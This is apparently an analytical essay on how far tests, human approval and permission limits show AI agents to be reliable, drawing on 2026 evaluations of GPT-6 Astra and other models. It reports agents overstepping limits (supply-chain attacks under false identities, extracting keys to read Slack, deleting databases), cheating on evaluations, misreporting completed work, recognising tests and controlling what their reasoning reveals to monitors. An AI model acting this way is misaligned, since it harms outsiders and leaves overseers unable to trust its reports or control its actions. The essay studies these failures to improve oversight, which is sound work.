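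The same correlation makes failures happen together after release, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. If a payment company changes the format of its records, thousands of shops that use the same model could start paying wrong refunds on the same morning. The average failure rate over the year could still be low, so it would be a poor measure of how much damage simultaneous failures could do.

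Attackers violate the assumption more completely because they choose the inputs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of planted instructions in the company's automated tests. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real attackers do better or worse depending on what they learn from each failure. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for such weaknesses, used a set of known attacks and allowed 15 attempts per scenario. It estimated a success rate of 8.5% against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's lower rate is clear progress, but neither figure is an upper bound on how often a determined fraudster could succeed with a new attack.

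### An attack that nobody asked for

Before GPT-6 Astra was released, AISI tested it for a failure that had occurred in AISI's July incident, when an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI recreated such conditions in a simulation.

A language model wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent faces a difficult hacking exercise, has already failed several times and seems to have internet access by accident. The agent could not reach anything outside the simulation. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, made up the result of every action, including replies from people the agent contacted. AISI ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns per run. Most runs began with a summary of earlier attempts, as often happens in long tasks once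 the history no longer fits in the model's input. AISI checked that its prompts had not encouraged the agent to attack outsiders. It also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of what the agent did.

In the worst runs, the agent noticed that the target seemed to use a particular open-source program. It wrote malicious code for that program, opened an account under a false identity and tried to persuade the maintainer to accept the code. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target gets from somebody else. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra tried to deliver the code in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the agent was still struggling to open an account,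 so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

AISI took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing and added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with unsanctioned action against outsiders fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Without the added sentence, Astra asked the operator for permission in 82% of runs in these scenarios. It always received an automatic message to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated the message as permission.

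An earlier version of AISI's test produced lower rates. OpenAI reported out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs, about 12%, and in only 2 of 500 when the instructions were clearer. AISI later made the simulation more realistic but may also have counted different actions, so the increase is hard to interpret. None of these percentages estimates how often Astra would attack outsiders in ordinary use, because AISI chose a situation that tempts agents to do so.

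The comparison between models ought to be more informative than the rates themselves. Yet it also depends on the test.

| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to deliver malicious code to an outside project | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacks a planted target during very hard hacking tasks | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or an access error | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
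| Retries or evades a block by a reviewing model | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Falsifies data labels in simulated research | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |

A regulator who saw only AISI's result would conclude that Astra overreaches much more than its predecessor, but the other four results suggest the opposite. The sharpest contrast is with OpenAI's planted-target test, which used the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI hid a second copy of the answer in nearby systems that the agent had no permission to attack, and Astra never attacked them. OpenAI warns that this result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary", and AISI's result supports that warning.

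OpenAI built its test after the break-in and says it did not train Astra on imitations of it, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised action in other tasks. Astra may have learned to leave nearby systems alone but not strangers' systems on the internet. Skill may also explain part of AISI's result, because a less capable model is more likely to get stuck on one of the many difficult steps in a supply-chain attack.

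The data-labelling test illustrates the rule of three. When the instructions explained how inaccurate labels could cause harm, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700. Without the explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or about 1 in 590. The bound was correct for the first instructions, but the observed rate was about eleven times that bound under other instructions that a user might easily have written.

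### When the agent cheats

A count of clean runs is also weak evidence if the scorer can't detect cheating. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

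METR normally counts runs in which the model cheats as failures, which puts GPT-5.6's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes raises it to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven full-time working weeks, as Transformer points out in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. The interval is so wide because METR then has no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

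METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That may well be right, but METR based it on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, not on the test it had set out to run. AISI had the same problem, reporting in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

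A bound on severe failures depends more on whether the scorer misses them at random than on how many it misses. If it misses a random half of them, the bound only doubles, and the developer can make up for this by doubling the number of runs. But no number of runs can provide a bound on a kind of failure that the scorer always misses.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Developers usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. The rate for Astra was 50.6% when it reasoned for as long as possible. Given this awareness and the short testing period of three days, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against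 Astra's alignment.

If Astra recognised half the tests and behaved perfectly in those, the other half would still be valid, and the true failure rate would be only about twice the measured one, provided that awareness was spread evenly across the runs. But a temptation planted by a tester is probably easier to recognise than an ordinary task, so awareness may be concentrated in the runs where the agent would otherwise have failed, and the true rate could be higher still.

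Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. An agent that believes it is in a simulation may attack because it expects to do no real harm. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of Astra's attacks, but they still find the behaviour concerning. The earlier incidents support their concern, since Claude models attacked real companies after wrongly concluding that they were in an exercise. Awareness therefore makes test results less certain, because they could either overstate or understate the risk.

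It is difficult to keep a capable agent from finding out where it is. AISI placed an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox and tried to hide its surroundings. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one staff member and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Written reasoning may also become less useful as a measure of a model's awareness of being tested. OpenAI found that Astra controls what appears in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and includes less incriminating material there. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, which it sometimes did, so they do not show that Astra hides anything of its own accord. Even so, a drop in how often a model mentions being tested would no longer be very reassuring.

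METR wrote in June that it found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. METR said it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Astra partly fits this description, as it misbehaved much less than Sol in most tests, recognised tests more often and was harder to monitor. But AISI's result counts against this suspicion, because a model that hid its bad behaviour from testers would be unlikely to have attacked strangers in 29% of their simulations.

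### When agents meet other agents

Most tests examine one agent at a time. No bound on a single agent's failure rate would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because the roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages could form more than 700,000 pairs.

OpenAI has begun to test whether agents try to contact each other. On hard hacking problems like those behind the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol speculated in its reasoning about other agents and how to reach them in 43% of a sample of runs. Astra did so in under 4%, and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2%. At that rate, 20,000 agents would make about 40 attempts, and if one agent succeeds in setting up a message board, all the others can use it.

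In another test, the agent had no internet access but could reach a simulated message board full of improper requests, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests do not measure contact between agents working for the same user in the same coding session, although it had noticed such contact internally.

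A developer can run many copies of its own model together, but it has less chance to test what happens when agents from different companies interact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may share a platform with agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. From the first setting towards the last, new kinds of failure appear and the deployer can apply fewer of the remedies.

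Suppose the shop's refund agent starts dealing with its customers' agents. One of them discovers that the shop's agent gives in after a third complaint and tells the others. Every agent may be behaving as its owner wants, and the shop still loses a lot of money. A test before release could include simulated versions of the customers' agents, but the developer would have to guess how the real ones will behave, and some of those will run on models that don't exist yet.

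### Getting more from fewer runs

Supporters of testing reply that counting failures discards useful information in the results. Two agents might both handle 1,000 requests without giving a harmful answer, even though one of them had a 10% chance of giving one on each of several requests. That agent is more dangerous, but a count of failures doesn't distinguish it from the other.

Jones and colleagues (2025) use this extra information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each request in a sample, they estimate the probability that the model produces a specified harmful behaviour. Nearly all the probabilities are tiny, but a few are larger. They found that the largest ones grow in a regular way as the sample grows, so they could fit the trend to a small sample and extend it to a much larger one. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested,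 for behaviours that included power-seeking actions and help with dangerous chemistry. If this worked equally well for agents, 30,000 runs might support a forecast for 30 million tasks.

There are good reasons to expect the forecast to work less well. Estimating a probability for each request takes fairly little computation when the output is a short answer, but many repetitions when the output is a 15-hour run. The forecast also depends on the trend continuing smoothly. If one unusual phrase in a billion reliably triggers a severe failure and similar phrases do nothing, a small sample will contain no sign of it. And the forecast covers only behaviours that somebody has thought to specify, on requests like those in the sample, so it cannot correct for an unrepresentative sample. Where these conditions hold, it can replace many test runs.

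Tests built from real traffic address that last weakness. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the final turn of each conversation, had Astra produce a new one, and used another model to simulate the tools. A monitoring program then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

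Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above, about 1 per 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. Neither model received a flag at grade 4, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, zero flags in 54,218 tasks puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 1 in 18,000 tasks.

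These are probably the best figures available for how often a frontier agent overreaches in normal work, but they have limits. A model flagged misbehaviour by judging the agent's reasoning, so it might have missed misbehaviour that Astra didn't write about. Replaying a single turn misses harm that builds up over a long run, which is how OpenAI's earlier long-running model caused trouble. The tasks came from OpenAI's employees, and OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about internal use. Past traffic also can't include the more ambitious tasks that people will give to a better model.

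Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Excluding the tasks where either model showed awareness changed the comparison only slightly, from 53% fewer grade 3 flags for Astra than for Sol to about 57% fewer. OpenAI also had a model compare replayed runs with the originals and choose the real one. It chose the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The replays were much more realistic than most tests, although the judge was another OpenAI model.

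AISI searched deliberately for failures, and its scenarios revealed in about 500 runs a behaviour that might never appear in 50,000 ordinary coding tasks. The developer can then fix or block the behaviour, which is often more useful than knowing accurately how often it occurs. The results can also help estimate that frequency if someone knows how many real tasks resemble the scenarios. If 1 task in 100,000 did, Astra's 29.2% attack rate would add about 3 attacks per million tasks, before any safeguards. Nobody has measured that share, and it could change as soon as agents get a new kind of work.

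A search that finds no failures is less reassuring, because the testers may simply have looked in the wrong place. AISI built its scenarios from incidents that had already happened. It thinks this approach can be expanded a great deal, but Help Net Security quotes it as saying that spotting failures with no precedent "remains an urgent and open technical question".

### Checking the predictions

Developers could find out how far to trust their tests by publishing predictions before a release and comparing them with what happens. A useful prediction would name the kind of failure, its severity, the type of task and the expected rate. During a limited release, an outside evaluator would apply the same definitions to real tasks and check a random sample by hand, to avoid depending entirely on the developer's monitor.

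OpenAI already has most of what it needs for a first comparison, because it monitors Astra's work inside the company. If the replay predicted real use well, another 54,218 tasks of the same kind should produce between 18 and 50 flags at grade 3 or above. A hundred flags would show that the replay had badly understated the problem. One comparison on one company's programmers wouldn't prove much about other uses, such as handling refunds or medical records, but similar comparisons across several developers, products and generations of models would.

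The tests would deserve considerable trust if observed failure rates were usually within a factor of two or three of the predictions, and if few serious failures were of a kind nobody had predicted. If real rates were often ten times higher than predicted, or if most serious failures were of an unpredicted kind, a clean result before release should count for much less in the decision to release a model. The record from 2026 leans towards the second outcome, since AISI and OpenAI wrote their most revealing tests only after agents had attacked outsiders.

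This comparison is less useful for the rarest and most severe failures. Checking a predicted rate of 1 in a million takes several million real tasks, and if the prediction is too low, somebody is harmed before developers find out. Developers can check their methods on milder failures instead, but they then have to assume that severe failures follow the same pattern. The Hugging Face break-in, in which hundreds of agents acted together, gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

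## Whether human approval and limited permissions make up for unreliability

A shop does not need proof that its refund agent almost never fails if a clerk catches wrong refunds or a payment limit keeps them small. People who want to govern how agents are used rely on both safeguards. Unlike a payment limit, approval works only if someone is paying attention when the request arrives.

### Rare errors and numerous requests

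People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they reported one, but there was no significant change in how well they could tell targets from everything else.

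When errors are rare, it is partly sensible for a clerk to stop fewer odd-looking refunds, because most of them are legitimate and stopping them all would annoy many honest customers. But the clerk will also let more of the wrong ones through.

It is uncertain how strongly this effect applies to people who approve agents' actions. Reading a command is quite different from searching a picture, and smaller studies reported larger effects, which may indicate publication bias. The effect was also stronger when experimenters told people after each image whether they were right, and reviewers of agents seldom get such quick feedback. Experience may not help much, since Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

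Suppose the shop replaces its agent with a better one, and the clerk reviews 1,000 refunds from each agent. The catch rates in this example are invented.

| | Old agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds per 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Share that the clerk catches (invented) | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong refunds that the shop pays | 10 | 5 |
| Refunds reviewed per error caught | 11 | 200 |

Suppose a clerk reviews every refund that a shop's AI agent proposes. The old agent makes 100 errors per 1,000 refunds, and the clerk catches 90 of them, so the shop pays 10 wrong refunds. A better agent makes only 10 errors, but the clerk catches just half of them, so the shop still pays 5. If the new agent made 20 errors and the clerk caught half, the shop would pay 10 wrong refunds, as many as it did with the old agent. Each error caught also takes more of the clerk's time. At a minute per refund, the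 clerk spends about 11 minutes per error caught with the old agent and more than three hours with the better one. The shop might reasonably stop reviewing if wrong refunds are small, but not if one of the rare errors could ruin it.

The safety of human approval depends on the number of requests as well as the error rate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is clicking "approve" out of habit, which is called approval fatigue. The system that sends more requests can therefore be less safe. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of approval prompts, and Google DeepMind expects attackers to wear reviewers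 down deliberately.

The shop could send the clerk only large or unusual refunds. The clerk would then see fewer requests, and a larger share of them would be wrong, which should help with both problems. Nobody would check the other refunds, so the shop would have to make sure they could not do much harm.

### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed, and argues that a law requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making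 anyone safer.

This is convincing up to a point, because experienced users are evidently not ignoring the agent. But users most often interrupted to supply context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), so more interruptions do not necessarily mean that users catch more dangerous actions. Users also cannot interrupt in time if the agent deletes a database in one second.

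For agents built by Anthropic's customers, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude made these estimates and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Careful reviewers could also approve that many, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only 1% of the requests were bad. When Claude presents a whole plan, users reject 39%. They are clearly reading the plans, even if they may reject some only because they prefer another approach. However, the agent may later depart from a plan they approved.

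In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with an AI agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue cannot be the main explanation, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They had little to lose, because they were working on someone else's code in a test environment. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most approval prompts with its own automated check, so it has an interest in human reviewers doing badly. People protecting their own database might do much better, though probably not well enough to catch nearly everything.

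### Trusting the agent's work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so the result can't be explained by errors being rare.

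People defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. A clerk can compare a refund with the order in a few seconds, but checking a long program or a diagnosis can take nearly as much skill as producing it.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment to real supervision of an agent. In it, 36 people used a coding agent to write short Python functions. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that passed the automatic checks, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would not have helped much.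 Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, while experience with agents made no noticeable difference.

People seemed to pay closer attention after an obvious failure, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden error. Six people did those 11 tasks, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, users of a more reliable agent would see fewer failures that remind them to check its work. The share of hidden errors that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw how their first three solutions had done, although practice may account for part of that increase.

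Better displays may help people find an agent's errors faster without making them much more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy.

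Supervision may also get worse over the years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, revive Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less able they are to take over when it fails. A clerk who only approves refunds may forget what a suspicious one looks like. Mitchell and colleagues want deployers to rotate reviewers and preserve their skills, and developers to make agents pause at important moments. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation, but the gap between beginners and advanced programmers gives some reason to worry about lost skill.

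### Limits on what an agent can do

Permission limits have to be built into the payment system or the database, because an agent can disregard a written instruction, as Replit's agent did during Jason Lemkin's code freeze.

The strictest limit is read-only access, which lets an agent look things up but not change them. With it, the agents involved could not have deleted Lemkin's database or published the post attacking Scott Shambaugh. But someone else then has to pay the refund or edit the code, so the agent is little more than an adviser. Read-only access also doesn't protect secrets. The agent that sent a user's login credentials to an attacker did not have to change any of the user's records. Preventing such leaks means withholding the credentials or restricting which sites the agent can contact, and an agent limited to a few approved sites is not much good at comparing prices.

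Spending limits let the agent do more. A $50 limit would not have stopped Operator's $31 purchase of eggs, but a limit of zero would have, and the user had asked only for a price. For the shop, a cap of $100 per customer means that ten wrong refunds to ten customers cost at most $1,000, even if the clerk misses every one. A fraudster with 1,000 false accounts could still take $100,000, so the shop also needs a daily limit, perhaps $2,000. Once the agent reaches that limit on a busy day, honest customers will have to wait for their refunds.

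Programmers can give an agent a separate test copy of the system. This would have protected Lemkin's live records, and it would have prevented an outage at Amazon if Kiro deleted a live environment as reported. A person still has to approve moving the finished changes to the live system, but only once per batch of work and after the programmers have run tests. A test copy doesn't help with tasks such as emailing a shop's customers, because the emails have to go to real people. The copy also has to be properly sealed off from real systems. Claude models attacked real companies from exercises that were not.

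Backups that the agent can't delete barely reduce its usefulness. They can reverse much of the damage from a failure, though they don't prevent it. Lemkin got his records back this way. But customers lose service while a system is being restored, and backups can't undo a password leak or retract a blog post that other people have already copied.

Delaying an irreversible action gives people time to stop it. If the shop held each refund for a day, a clerk could review the day's refunds together and notice four payments of $100 to the same customer, each of which would look normal alone. A delay and a notification would also have given Operator's user time to cancel the eggs, and the owner of the agent that attacked Shambaugh time to read the post. This would have helped only if they had checked what the agent was about to do. Delays also make an agent useless for urgent work, such as repairing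 a website that is down.

People remove limits that get in their way. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands skip approval, and many of those rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off. An employer that wants its limits to last should probably make sure that the people slowed down by them cannot change them.

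### Matching the safeguard to the task

Partnership on AI proposes three criteria for deciding where agents most need automated monitoring, which can cover far more actions than people have time to review. The criteria are the stakes of an action, whether anyone can reverse it, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design allows it to do. They can also help in choosing permissions. The table applies the first two criteria. The safeguards it lists follow from the discussion above, not from Partnership on AI.

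| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Drafting a web page: let the agent work | Sending meeting reminders: limit the number and the recipients |
| High stakes | Changing important code in a test copy: test and approve it before it goes live | Paying a large refund or changing a prescription: delay it, and have a qualified person check it independently |

The third criterion matters because tools can be more dangerous in combination. An agent that can only read customers' files may be safe, and so may one that can only send email, but an agent that can do both can leak the files. Partnership on AI therefore recommends stronger controls for agents that choose and combine their own tools or keep memory between sessions.

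Deployers can make many tasks safer without a better model by making more of an agent's actions reversible. For example, a backup makes most deletions reversible, and a one-day hold on a payment gives people a day to cancel it.

An unreliable agent is acceptable where limited permissions alone keep the worst outcome tolerable. This covers research using only public information, drafting, programming in a sealed copy with backups, and small, capped refunds. Limited permissions and human approval do not make up for unreliability where the job requires the power to do serious and lasting harm and a harmful error looks like ordinary work. An agent that changes prescriptions cannot do its job with read-only access, so patients depend on a pharmacist noticing a plausible but wrong dose. These safeguards are also a poor fit for agents that publish things about strangers, because the deployer chooses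 the limits but the strangers suffer the harm.

### Measuring how much reviewers catch

Large refunds, changes to live systems and emails to customers fall in between. Whether approval makes them safe depends on how many errors reviewers catch on the job, which deployers could measure.

Many countries require airports to use a system that projects false images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). A shop could likewise plant wrong refunds among the agent's requests and block the payment if the clerk approves one. With 100 planted errors, the shop could measure a catch rate of 50% to within about ten percentage points.

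Planting errors to measure how well the shop's clerks catch them would also change how well they do. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, people found more rare targets when the researchers added known ones, apparently because they came to expect more targets. The clerks would probably do better during the measurement than before it, and the shop would have to keep planting errors to keep the benefit. The improvement in the experiments was also mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones, so a clerk who gets good at spotting wrong amounts may still miss a fraudster's false account.

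Deployers would need to report catch rates alongside how many requests each reviewer handled, how rare real errors were and how long the reviewer had been working. They should also record how often permission limits blocked legitimate work, how often users removed those limits, and how much damage the remaining errors did, including to outsiders. If catch rates stayed near 90% as errors became rarer, human approval could make up for a good deal of unreliability, even in serious work. If catch rates fell towards those of Anthropic's testers, deployers would have to rely on limits, and give people or much more reliable agents the tasks that limits cannot make safe.

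## Whether developers hold back models on their own evidence

If an agent that changes prescriptions tends to choose plausible but wrong doses, tighter permissions will not make it safe. Patients then depend partly on the developer deciding not to release it for prescribing. The developer sees the test results first, but it loses sales if it holds the agent back because of them.

### What the safety policies measure

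Many large developers have published policies on when they would hold back a model, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares those of twelve companies. Typically, the company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it and tests its models. If a model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on user requests or better protection of the model's weights. Nine of the twelve policies include conditions for stopping a release, and eight for stopping development.

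The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Refunding $400 instead of $40 does not bring an agent close to any of these thresholds. A less capable model may even pass more easily than a more capable one, because a model that cannot plan a cyberattack stays below the cyber threshold even if it often deletes databases by mistake.

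A few policies come closer to covering the failures of agents. Google DeepMind's has thresholds for misalignment, and those of xAI and the Korean company Naver cover loss of control. These categories could include an agent that evades its operators, but probably not one that buys eggs without the user's permission.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, tracks AI capabilities in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, as well as AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* treats long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards only as research categories, which OpenAI studies but does not track in the same way. OpenAI also estimates how likely and how severe a loss of control would be in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal obligations. But it still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most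 serious risks.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which largely dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The new version does not seem to have appeared by late November.

A developer that looked only at dangerous capabilities could therefore release an agent that misreports its own work. In September, OpenAI held back an agent partly because it did this.

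### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, a month after GPT-6 Astra. It built the model for ChatGPT and Codex, to do harder tasks with less human help, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian account of a Reuters report. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the release, without giving a new date.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons to The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse on what the company calls "scope authorization". It would go ahead with a task without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

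These faults are worse together. Suppose the shop's agent evades its $100 limit by splitting a refund into four parts. The clerk can correct this if the agent reports what it did, but has no reason to look if the agent reports a single ordinary refund.

It is unclear who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership decides after advice from the Safety Advisory Group, but the public accounts do not name a person or committee. OpenAI does not appear to have published the model's scores on these tests, or the scores that would have been good enough.

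OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model, which is the network before the later training that shapes its behaviour. That training is largely reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts it towards whatever scored well. OpenAI wants to try more of this training on the same base to produce future GPT-6 models. If that works, the company will have delayed a product and lost some computing time, a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning a model for good.

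On CNBC, Altman described the decision not to release the model as part of the "normal course" of business, according to thezvi. He said the model would not have been good for users. If OpenAI really does withhold models routinely, that is mildly encouraging, because it will probably do so again. But Altman's reason is also commercial, since customers don't want an agent that lies to them about its work. Withholding the model served both safety and sales, so his explanation is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with an agent that customers loved but that harmed other people, such as one that got low prices by harassing suppliers.

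Holding back this model was also a fairly small sacrifice for OpenAI. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models only the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*), so customers had plenty of new models to use. But thezvi thought the cancellation left Anthropic in a strong position with its Opus 5.5 model, and OpenAI had to announce the decision just before its own developer conference.

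### Too capable or too unreliable

OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra differently. On 7 August it concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this level as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI released the model that month with stronger safeguards, including restrictions on its use for cyberattacks.

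A developer can restrict a dangerous capability and still sell the rest of the model, because a filter that blocks help with break-ins does not stop the model from writing a spreadsheet. Dishonesty about completed work is much harder to filter out, because any task can end with a false report. A monitor that compares the report with the log would catch some cases, but the developer mostly has to retrain an agent that misreports its work. OpenAI may therefore have treated the two models differently as much because of the remedies available as because of which danger it considered worse.

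GPT-6 Astra also had bad results, including the out-of-scope attacks in AISI's simulations. OpenAI may have had good reasons to release it anyway, since it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most other tests and its classifiers would probably have blocked many of the attacks. But without published pass marks, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI held both models to the same standard or just refuses to release a model worse than the last one. A rule that only blocks worse models would allow a series of models that started out bad and improved slightly each time.

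### A review before each stage

OpenAI published a three-stage process for releasing models in November 2026. Before a model moves to the next stage, the company reviews the model and its safeguards, and asks whether the safeguards are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

The early reviews matter most for cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. OpenAI checks the sandboxes it uses for research by having teams of its strongest models try to access the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should not be able to reach.

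Once employees start using a model for real work, OpenAI monitors every internal use that involves tools. It also tests how reliably a monitor can spot unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. IT之家 reports that a "Control Room" can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. Researchers don't have to build their own off switch for each experiment, which removes the risk that they forget to.

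The process is weakest where it relies on judgment. "Sufficient" has no numerical threshold, and OpenAI writes only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations and that a board committee may oversee them. A stricter process would specify which results automatically stop a model and who must agree before it continues.

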